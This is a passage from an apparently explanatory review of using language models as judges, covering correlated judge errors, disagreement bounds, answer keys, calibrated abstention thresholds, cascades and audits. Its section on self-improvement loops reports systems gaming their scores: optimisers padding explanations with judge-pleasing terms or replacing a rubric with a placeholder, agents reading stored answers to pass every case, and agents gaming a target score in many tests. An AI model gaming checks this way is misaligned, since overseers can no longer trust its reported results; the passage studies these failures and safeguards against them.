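| Accuracy of network 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy of network 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Share of records with the rarer label | 10.0% | 8.9% | 17.9% |

The networks' errors were nearly independent, with correlations of about 0.02, because Corrada-Emmanuel designed the networks that way. Each network learned from different records and different facts about the people in them, and a search tried about 100 ways of dividing up those facts. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the theory does not guarantee that three independent judges can be built for a given task.

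Developers can't easily do the same with language models, which learn from overlapping text and often from one another's outputs. In Kohli's panel, the models' errors were far from independent. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Each pair then agrees on 84% of items, and the formula gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.68, or an accuracy of 91% instead of 80%, because shared mistakes raise the agreement rate.

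The record sometimes shows such a failure. If the formula returns an impossible accuracy, such as 110%, the errors on those items were not independent. A plausible result like 91% passes this check but would fail a stricter one. A true accuracy is always a ratio of two whole numbers, so a result with an unresolved square root also proves some dependence. Most real panels would fail this stricter test, since a finite sample nearly always contains some correlation by chance, and the test doesn't measure how much. Corrada-Emmanuel considers it more interesting in theory than in practice. Correlated judges can also pass it.

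Small correlations distort the result most when one judge is close to guessing. The denominator in the simple formula is then near zero, so a slight change in the agreement rates changes the result a lot.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty because two diagnostic tests may respond to the same substance in the blood and so fail on the same patients. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that once their model allowed for this dependence, the data were no longer sufficient for a unique estimate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones depend on each other. That knowledge comes from outside the record, as does any reason to think the judges beat chance.

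Still, assuming independence when it doesn't fully hold may be better than treating one imperfect evaluator as the truth, which developers do whenever they use an expensive judge's verdicts as reference labels. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, both approaches biased the estimates, but wrongly assuming independence biased them much less.

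### What disagreement can prove

The third premise concerns confirmation, and a check that cannot confirm a score may still refute one. When two judges disagree about an item with two possible labels, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of the items and are both wrong on a share *s*, their error rates add up to

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*s* ≥ *d*

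The two judges who disagreed on 10 of 100 items therefore have error rates that sum to at least 10%, and the worse of them is right on at most 95, however their errors are correlated. A developer can use this bound to detect inaccurate judges without labels. If both judges are supposed to be at least 90% accurate, disagreement on more than 20% of items proves that at least one falls short, though not which one. Disagreement on fewer items doesn't show whether both meet the target, because *s* could be large.

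*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this idea to three or more labels. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, and a program looks for any mix of true labels under which every judge could meet it. If no such mix exists, at least one judge is below the minimum.

However, the paper makes an error in its own example, though not in the logic of the method. GPT-4 and a group of researchers had each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. The paper reports that they could not both have been right more than half the time on every kind of verdict, but the published counts allow it. Suppose the first answer was better in 7 pairs, the second was better in 13, and 5 were ties. One grader could then have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, respectively, and the other on 4, 13 and 3, which are all more than half. The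 alarm therefore should not have gone off.

Consistency checks have a similar limit. They can expose a judge that changes its verdict when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, but a judge that never changes its verdict also passes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, such as widening "in this basin" to "in all basins". The second figure is more informative, but measuring it required human annotators to establish which edits should change the verdict.

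### Checks that reach outside the pipeline

As for the first premise, an automated pipeline doesn't have to be closed. It can run a program on test inputs, send a proof to a proof checker, or compare a result with an answer key. These checks meet the condition in the third premise because their results depend on whether the answer is right. For example, a program that crashes on a test input fails the test even if every judge approves of it.

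Such a check confirms only what it covers. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. An answer key can also be wrong, as rereading the HaluEval labels showed.

A source document also brings in outside information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), three judges looked for unsupported claims with and without the source text. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the source was far better than the best one without it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. For this task, showing the cheap judge the source would have improved accuracy more than escalating to an expensive judge without it.

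### A reference-free judge as a hidden solver

A reference-free judge has no such material, but it does have whatever it learned in training. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model how much that is worth. In their model, the judge privately solves the problem and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The judge's private solution does not depend on the answer it is judging, and is right with probability *c*.
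2. When the private solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers, where *k* is the number of possible answers.
3. The judge gives a score of 1 to an answer that matches its solution and 0 to any other.

The judge accepts a right answer whenever its own solution is right, which has probability *c*. It accepts a wrong answer only when its own solution is that same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

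AUC here uses the same calculation as the AUROC for error ranking, with ties counting as half, but it compares the scores of right and wrong answers instead of the confidence of right and wrong verdicts. If *T* is the chance of accepting a right answer and *F* the chance of accepting a wrong one, the right answer wins outright with probability *T*(1 − *F*), and the two tie with probability *TF* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *F*). Adding half the second expression to the first gives ½(1 + *T* − *F*). Substituting the two probabilities gives

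AUC = ½(1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)) = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

With four possible answers and *c* = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so AUC is 0.80. If the judge can only guess at the solution, *c* is 0.25. It then accepts 25% of both right and wrong answers, and AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The formula gives an upper limit if judges tend to share mistakes with the models they judge. Suppose the judge with *c* = 0.7 makes the same mistake as the other model whenever both are wrong. It then accepts 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, and AUC falls to 0.70. With *c* = 0.3, a judge that accepted half of the wrong answers would have an AUC of 0.40, so solving problems better than chance is necessary but not sufficient for an AUC above 0.5.

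To test the model, the team measured how often judges could solve problems themselves and how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Haiku produced the answers while an optimiser rewrote its instructions, and the judges' scores did not affect the rewriting.

| Task | Judge | Problems solved | AUC limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Claude Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
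| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Claude Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Claude Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The last row exceeds the limit. In the first three rows, the team compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The science questions had only one answer each, so that comparison was across different questions. A judge can do well there by giving low scores on hard questions without reading the answers. Haiku may also solve problems better when it can read someone else's reasoning. Either explanation is plausible, but allowing both makes the model hard to refute.

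Four judges from other developers followed the broad pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 in mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions, but 4 of their 12 results exceed the formula's limit for their measured ability. These comparisons also mixed questions. That could explain why two results on factual questions exceed the limit, but probably not why one in mathematics does, because mixing made little difference there for Sonnet. The evidence for a link between solving and judging is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

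A developer who wants to use the model has to measure *c* on the task itself. Sonnet solved 84% of the science questions it finished, but 62.6% when unfinished questions counted as failures. It solved 54.7% of the questions in a newer set on the same subjects.

The first assumption is wrong when checking is easier than solving. For example, few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone can check that 89 times 97 is 8,633. A judge can catch a wrong unit or an invalid step in a proof even if it can't solve the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore limit the model to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or evidence. The assumption can also fail when the judge is able to solve the problem. GPT-4, for instance, accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve on its own.

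### Judging solar-cell answers with and without the key

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) shows how much an answer key can matter when the judge can't work out the answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from a database of 45,441 devices. Typical questions asked for a median across many papers or the number of papers that met some condition. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3 14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges marked every answer under three conditions: with the answer key, with the passages and database queries the system had used, and with only the question and the system's answer.

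| Judge | Material | Matches the true label | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | answer key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | passages and queries | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | neither | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | answer key | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
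| Qwen3 14B | passages and queries | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | neither | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | answer key | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | passages and queries | 70.5% | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | neither | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

A judge that rejected everything would match the true label 79.6% of the time. Without the key, Opus was only about five points more accurate than that, and both small judges were less accurate. With the key, the smallest judge was about as accurate as Opus without it.

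The passages helped Opus very little because there were at most eight of them, while a median might depend on hundreds of papers. Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without. A paper usually reports many devices, and Opus couldn't determine whether the figure in the answer belonged to the right one.

When given passages and queries, Opus rejected a third of the right answers, but it happened to accept about as many wrong ones. Its judgments therefore gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. At the same error rates, they would give 38% if half the answers were right. A developer who saw only the 20.8% could not tell that the match was a coincidence.

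The small judges also misranked the six systems. Without the key, both gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3 14B accepted 68% of that system's errors and Qwen3 8B accepted 91%. Qwen3 14B had also written all the answers, so as a judge it may have been repeating its own mistakes. Opus accepted the largest share of wrong answers from the best system, which queried the database. Without the key, it accepted 46.6% of them and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. It accepted 26.0% when it could see the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the key.

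These questions are an extreme case, because almost nobody could answer them without the database. The near-perfect score with the key shows only that Opus can compare an answer with a given number. But once someone has computed the key, reusing it takes little work, and in this study providing it improved accuracy more than replacing the smallest judge with the strongest.

### Systems that improve themselves on their own scores

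In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes changes to itself, scores the results and keeps the changes that score best. An error in the scores therefore misreports a result and also affects which changes the system keeps. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that such a system needs a signal that does not come from its own preferences or from another model acting as a checker.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure in loops that rewrote the instructions for agents and judges working on contracts, legal compliance and code. In four of them, the score rose or looked perfect for the wrong reason.

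| What happened | Apparent result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge liked | Pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no better at finding defects |
| Agents found stored answers in their working folders | 100% of 47 contract cases passed | 68.1% passed once the answers were out of reach |
| The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder | Average rating error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The judge's replies were unreadable, and the software recorded each as a 3 |
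| A software bug reversed some reference labels | Agreement with the labels rose | The optimiser deleted correct rules on tax clauses |

Only the first case involved a judge approving the wrong thing. In the second and fourth, the pipeline had outside labels, but the agents could read them or the labels were wrong. Outside information therefore protects a loop only if it is correct and the system cannot access it.

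Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make a system's answers worse. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model write answers that had to meet specific constraints, then revise them on a judge's advice, while a program counted how many constraints the answers met. When the judge saw the answer but not the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and further rounds lowered it again. The share was 87% when the model was told to revise without any advice, and 90% when it was given a correct list of the failed constraints. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share almost as much as one that saw only the answer. Question answering also got worse when the judge lacked the source material, but arithmetic showed no clear change.

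Chen, Wei and colleagues let judges decide which changes to an agent's instructions to keep. In mathematics, where the judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones, the agent finished at 23.8%, compared with 35.0% when changes were accepted at random. On factual questions, a judge that could tell them apart never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. Its agent finished at 82.5%, no better than the 87.5% from random acceptance. With only two or three runs of each kind, the results are tentative, but they suggest that a judge can block harmful changes and still do no better than random acceptance.

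Some loops improve using their own scores. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained 10.3 points on clinical tasks while a fixed copy of it filled every supporting role. It gained only 4.0 points when the system could not retrieve documents, so much of the improvement may have come from outside information. Performance on research tasks declined. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used one score as the agents' target and a separate score to decide which agents survived. On 38 tests of a kind not used for selection, the first agent gamed the score in 55% of tests and the last agent tested did so in 32%.

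These results are compatible with the argument that a system cannot confirm its own improvement, because both studies measured more than the score that the loop was optimising. Such measurements can also show that a model has got worse. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) compared a model trained by R-Zero, a method that uses no outside labels, with the untrained original. In two evaluations of creative writing, the trained version won only 48.8% and 46.5% of comparisons. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model's other abilities declined while its target score kept rising.

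An outside check can also go out of date as the system changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates on one agent's work do not in general apply to another's. A judge validated on an agent's first version may therefore have different error rates on the tenth. The paper's remedy includes labelling a random sample of new items as the work continues, but the paper does not test this with live judges.

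Wahi's remedy is to let fixed rules override language models. The agent under test runs in an environment without stored answers. The models that propose changes have no tools and no memory of the previous round. Before a language model reviews a proposed change, ordinary code rejects it if it adds too much text, tells the agent to read files or breaks the required output format. The system also hides some cases from the models that propose changes. Each set of tests can include a case that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

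In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed the code's checks and been approved by the reviewing model, and only rerunning the tests showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Wahi acknowledges several limits. Code catches only the faults that someone has written a rule for. The reviewing model has the usual weaknesses of a judge, and because a proposer gets up to three attempts, it can adapt to what the reviewer tends to approve. Most of the hidden sets had only four to eight cases. On the largest, which had 19, the pass rate rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point rise on the visible cases. But a language model scored both sets, so the result shows that the changes also worked on new cases by that model's standard, which may differ from a contract lawyer's. All the models came from one family, and there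 was no comparison run without the safeguards.

The loops that tried to improve a judge had a related problem, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 code repositories in the test. A model tuned to match the engineers supplied the reference scores for the other 39. Four rounds of rewriting the code-quality rubric did not raise the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above its initial 46.3%. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

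## Guaranteed agreement with human labels

A set of human labels provides outside information that a closed pipeline lacks. With a few hundred labels, a developer can limit how often the accepted verdicts are wrong, though the labels can't show whether a particular new verdict is right. To stay within the error limit, the pipeline usually has to leave some items undecided.

### Judging or abstaining

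In selective evaluation, a judge returns a verdict only when its confidence is at or above a threshold *τ*, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests passing the undecided items to people, who cost far more than a model. Dropping them instead avoids that cost but changes what the scores measure, because the items that remain tend to be easier.

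Jung and colleagues, who devised the simulated annotators, also showed how to choose *τ* so that

P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If several people rated an item, the human label is the majority's choice.

The tolerated risk *α* is the largest share of accepted verdicts on future items that may disagree with the human label. The failure probability *δ* allows for the chance that the labelled set is unusually easy. Suppose both are 0.1, and 1,000 developers each draw their own labelled set and follow the procedure. On average, at least 900 of them will get a threshold at which 90% or more of the accepted verdicts match the human label. The rest will fall short of 90% and won't be able to tell from their labelled sets.

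The guarantee covers the accepted items as a group. If 90% of them are easy, with a 5% disagreement rate, and the other 10% are hard, with a 55% rate, the overall rate is 10%. A developer who needs the limit to hold on the hard items has to label and calibrate them separately.

### Lowering the threshold step by step

The developer starts with a high threshold and counts the labelled items that the judge accepts, *n*, and the accepted verdicts that disagree with the label, *w*. The observed rate *w*/*n* may be low by luck. The developer therefore computes an upper bound, the highest true rate that could still plausibly produce so few disagreements:

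*R*⁺ = the largest *R* for which P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *w*) ≥ *δ*

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* verdicts when each has a chance *R* of disagreeing.

Suppose the judge accepts 100 items, 5 of its verdicts disagree with the human labels, and *δ* is 0.1. If the true disagreement rate were 9.1%, there would be a 10% chance of seeing five or fewer disagreements, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The upper bound is therefore 9.1%. If the tolerated risk is 10%, the threshold passes, but it would have failed with six disagreements.

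After each pass, the developer lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation. The next table continues the invented example.

| Threshold | Items accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.85 | 130 | 9 | 6.9% | 10.7% |

The bound exceeds the 10% limit at a threshold of 0.85, so the developer keeps 0.90, even though the observed rate at 0.85 is well within the limit.

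The developer must stop at the first failure, even if a lower threshold might pass. Each test has a chance of up to *δ* of passing a threshold whose true rate is too high, and a developer who tried fifty thresholds and kept the most convenient one would run that risk many times. If the list is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the search can end at a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

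The bound also sets a minimum number of labels. Even with no disagreements and *δ* at 0.1, the judge must accept 22 labelled items to certify a risk of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. A judge that accepts only a fifth of the items needs about five times as many labels. A developer can't certify the result with labels already used to pick the judge or tune its prompt. For panels of judges, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) divides a budget of labels into separate sets for choosing the candidates, fitting the rule that combines them and validating the final choice.

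### Extending the guarantee to a cascade

In a cascade, the developer first finds a threshold for the cheapest judge. The developer then removes the labelled items that this judge accepts and uses the rest to find a threshold for the second judge, and so on. Items that the last judge doesn't accept remain undecided, whereas the fallback in the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra always gave a verdict.

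With *m* judges, each search uses *δ*/*m* in place of *δ*. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates on the items they accept, so it can't exceed the highest of those rates. The cascade's rate is therefore above *α* only if at least one judge's rate is above *α*, and the chance of that is at most *m* × *δ*/*m* = *δ*.

The stricter tests reduce coverage. With three judges and an overall *δ* of 0.1, a judge with 5 disagreements in 100 has an upper bound of 10.9% on its disagreement rate and fails a test it would have passed as the only judge. With 4 disagreements, the bound is 9.5% and the judge passes.

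### Results with 2024 models

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on TL;DR, a set of summaries with several human ratings each. Their cascade ran from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, and they estimated confidence with simulated annotators. They used 500 labelled items, set *α* and *δ* to 0.1, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
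|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted at confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold tuned on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, accepted at confidence of 0.9 or more | 64.6% | 0% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade with the upper bound succeeded about as often as *δ* requires, and GPT-4 supplied only 43.5% of its verdicts. Tuning GPT-4's threshold on the observed rate failed about half the time because, like the point rule for JEV's cascade, it sets a threshold close to the limit. The cascade provided its guarantee with coverage only two points lower than that of the tuned GPT-4.

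The target was 85% on ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The cascade covered 63.2% of pairs, met the target in 91.0% of runs and took only 17.5% of its verdicts from GPT-4. Whether it saved money depended on the number of simulated annotators. With five, the fees for OpenAI's models were 2.8 times the cost of asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, they were 0.66 times that cost, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

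These coverage figures come from judges that are now more than two years old. A newer judge that is more accurate, or ranks its errors better, should leave fewer items undecided. The guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's quality, because a poor judge abstains more often.

### Weaker guarantees

Some methods gain coverage by weakening the guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the disagreement rate only on average over all the labelled sets that a developer might have drawn. Its rule accepts a threshold if the number of disagreements is at most *αn* − 1. With *n* = 100 accepted items and a tolerated risk of *α* = 10%, it allows 9 disagreements, whereas the exact bound allows 5.

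In their tests with a 10% limit, the average rate over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%. With an average so close to the limit, many individual splits probably exceeded it. A developer has only one labelled set, so a limit that holds on average gives less protection than one that holds for most labelled sets. On chat questions from MT-Bench, coverage ranged from 25% with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 54% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

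The same team used the exact bound in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), where a judge that is uncertain about a factual answer searches the web, judges again, and abstains only if it is still uncertain. On one set of factual questions, searching raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7% to 82% at a tolerated risk of 20%. At a tolerated risk of 5%, coverage on that set was zero even with searching.

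The method needs two thresholds, one before the search and one after it. The proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments tried many pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage. This brings back the problem of repeated chances, which a stricter variant addresses by dividing *δ* by the number of pairs. The main results report average error rates over 100 splits. The guarantee is that the error rate stays below the limit in 95% of splits, and an average below the limit doesn't show this.

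### Whether higher confidence means lower risk

The step-by-step search works best when disagreement rises steadily as the threshold falls. The guarantee can still hold without this steady rise, because the argument about the first bad threshold doesn't depend on it. But coverage is lower, because a cluster of errors at very high confidence stops the search before it reaches a useful threshold.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with people did not always rise with confidence from simulated annotators. They proposed training a small neural network to estimate confidence instead. The network takes as input the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example verdicts. It is trained on pairs of verdicts, one right and one wrong, to score the right one higher by some margin. With Llama 3 70B as the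 judge on AlpacaEval, the network raised AUROC from 0.616 to 0.705.

They then used the new confidence measure in Jung and colleagues' procedure, with a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B. The target was 85% agreement and *δ* was 0.1.

| Data set | Coverage, simulated annotators | Runs that met the target | Coverage, learned confidence | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
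| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

Learned confidence did better on every data set, but with *δ* at 0.1, the cascade should have met the target in at least about 90% of runs. On HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did so in barely half. With ordinary label probabilities, the same cascade met the target in none of 1,000 runs. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rank cases by risk. That can't be the whole explanation if the search stops at the first failed threshold, so something in how the team searched or scored the thresholds probably contributed.

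The learned confidence also requires a lot of data and computation. It took about 3,000 extra training examples for each data set, six times the size of the labelled set. The judge has to run with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that is 5 × 31 = 155 prompts per item.

### Choosing among more than two answers

Confidence becomes harder to interpret when a judge has to pick the best of many answers, because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives one of ten answers a probability of 0.35 and each of the others about 0.07. On another question, it gives the top two answers 0.45 and 0.44. The second verdict has the higher confidence, even though its top two answers are nearly tied.

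Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (August 2026). They compared the agreement rate at 20 thresholds and counted how many pairs were in the wrong order. A score of 0 means that agreement always rises with the threshold, and a random order scores about 0.5. When Qwen2.5 72B judged summaries, the score was 0.14 for 5 answers, 0.24 for 10 and 0.34 for 20.

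Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the developer ranks the answers to each labelled question by the judge's probability and notes the rank of the answer that people preferred. The shortlist for each new question contains the top *k* answers, where *k* is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest of those ranks. With 499 labelled questions and *α* at 0.1, that is the 450th smallest. If that rank is 3, the shortlist contains the top three answers, and it includes the answer people prefer at least 90% of the time on average.

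In the second stage, the judge picks the top answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains. The developer sets the required lead with the same step-by-step search, using a tolerated risk of *ε*. Together, the two stages are meant to give agreement of at least (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), which is 81% when *ε* and *α* are both 0.1. This bound also requires that the shortlist is no more likely to have missed the preferred answer when the lead is larger. The team supports this assumption with data but can't prove it.

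With GPT-OSS 120B choosing among ten summaries, the shortlist raised coverage from 56% to 70% and the share of splits that met the 81% agreement target from 76.4% to 96.8%. These success rates may be unreliable because they are inconsistent with the agreement figures in the same table. Without the shortlist, agreement averaged 85% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By Cantelli's inequality, at most about 16% of splits could then fall below 81%, even allowing for rounding, but the reported failure rate is 23.6%.

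### Whether new items resemble the labelled ones

These guarantees all assume that the labelled items and the new ones come from the same source. But developers usually label answers from existing models, then use the thresholds to judge a new one. Jung and colleagues simulated this by splitting ChatArena so that no model appeared in both the labelled set and the test set. With an 85% target, the cascade still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, but coverage fell to 55.4%, from 63.2% in the ordinary test.

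Badshah and colleagues tested a different change by repeating their web searches about three months later. The pages found had changed considerably, with an average overlap of 0.47 on one data set and 0.40 on another, where 1 means the same three pages and 0 means none in common. With the old thresholds, average error rates stayed below their limits and coverage changed little.

Both changes were mild, since the first kept the same kind of conversation and the second kept the same questions and answers. Neither test covers a move to a new task, where corrections to a judge's confidence often fail and new labels are safer.

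### When people disagree about the label

Under the guarantee, a verdict is correct if it matches the human label, so the guarantee's meaning depends on what the label represents. Jung and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90.2% of raters agreed with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged and 81.5% on pairs that it left undecided. The cascade therefore abstained more often where people disagreed, which is what a developer would want.

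Even on the judged pairs, a judge that always matched the majority of raters would match a randomly chosen rater only about 90% of the time. Each ChatArena label in the main experiment came from a single rater, so even that judge could not reach a 95% target unless it judged only the pairs that raters disagreed on least.

Some disagreement between raters is legitimate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where more than one label is reasonable, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. Most rating forms use forced choice, so a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one. With a response set, the rater instead marks every reasonable option.

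Suppose 20% of raters accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 40% accept either. If everyone in the last group picks "no" when forced to choose, only 20% of the labels are "yes", although 60% of raters would accept it. The team proves that forced choices can't be used to work out raters' response sets, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the form has an option for each possible set, such as "maybe" for raters who accept both.

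This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on toxic comments, where raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a combined option for "not toxic" and "hard to say". The data don't show what share of the raters who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", so the team tested several possible shares. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the majority label. But if the share was 30%, Sonnet made the same decision as the raters' response sets on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, so choosing by agreement with the majority label picked the worse judge. If the share was 20% or less, Sonnet was the right choice. A developer who has only forced choices can't tell which case applies, so a guarantee based on those labels has the same uncertainty.

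The number of ratings per item matters too. In the team's simulations, a decision based on one rating differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item worked as well as three without it. This helps a developer with a fixed budget, because the upper bound needs many items, and 500 ratings cover 500 items at one rating each but only about 167 at three.

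### Auditing accepted verdicts

The labelled set includes items that the first stage judges with high confidence as well as those it escalates. Once the pipeline is running, the fallback evaluates only the escalated items, so the developer gets no second opinion on the confident verdicts. If the first stage makes confident errors more often on new items, accuracy can fall while the share escalated and the fees stay the same. JEV, for example, made confident errors more often when the wrong answers were polished, and a running cascade would have kept those errors.

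The remedy is to draw some accepted items at random and get reference labels for them. The sample must be random because checking only the least confident of the accepted verdicts would miss the errors that matter here. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audits is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3% of accepted verdicts were wrong, an audit of 100 would find no errors with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. Finding no errors therefore puts an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. If the pipeline has accepted 7,000 verdicts, about 200 of them could be wrong. One error among the 100 audited verdicts would raise the limit to 4.7%. To lower it to 1%, a developer would need to audit 299 verdicts and find no errors.

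Using a stronger language model for the audit saves money, but the model can miss the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the wrong answers in JEV's highest confidence band on the seven panels with scales, compared with 33.6% to 63.7% expected by chance. An audit by those models would have approved most of JEV's confident errors. Some apparent errors may reflect conventions missing from the rubrics, but a human auditor would at least have revealed the mismatch.

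The best evidence on random checks comes from a related problem. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies how a company should assign models to different kinds of work. The company's records show each model's scores only on the requests it received, so a model may look good because it got easy ones. Running a random sample of requests through each model removes this bias. On a benchmark where the scores were accurate, randomly checking 35% of the model-task combinations cut the loss from poor assignments by 32%, while unlimited checks of the same kind would have cut it by 36%.

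Random checks did not help in the same way when the score was a poor measure. Khosravi and Huo used records from a video service, with clicks as the score and "likes" as the outcome that mattered. Trusting the records gave a loss of 1.76 in the study's units. Removing the selection bias perfectly, while still scoring by clicks, gave a loss of 2.01, because the selection bias had partly cancelled the bias from using clicks. The difference is less than two standard errors, so the correction may not have increased the loss, but there is no sign that it reduced it. When likes replaced clicks as the score, the same correction reduced the loss to zero.

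## Unbiased averages from a mix of cheap and expensive scores

Many developers need only an average, such as a model's success rate. They do not need guarantees for individual verdicts if they can estimate how far wrong verdicts shift the average and subtract that shift.

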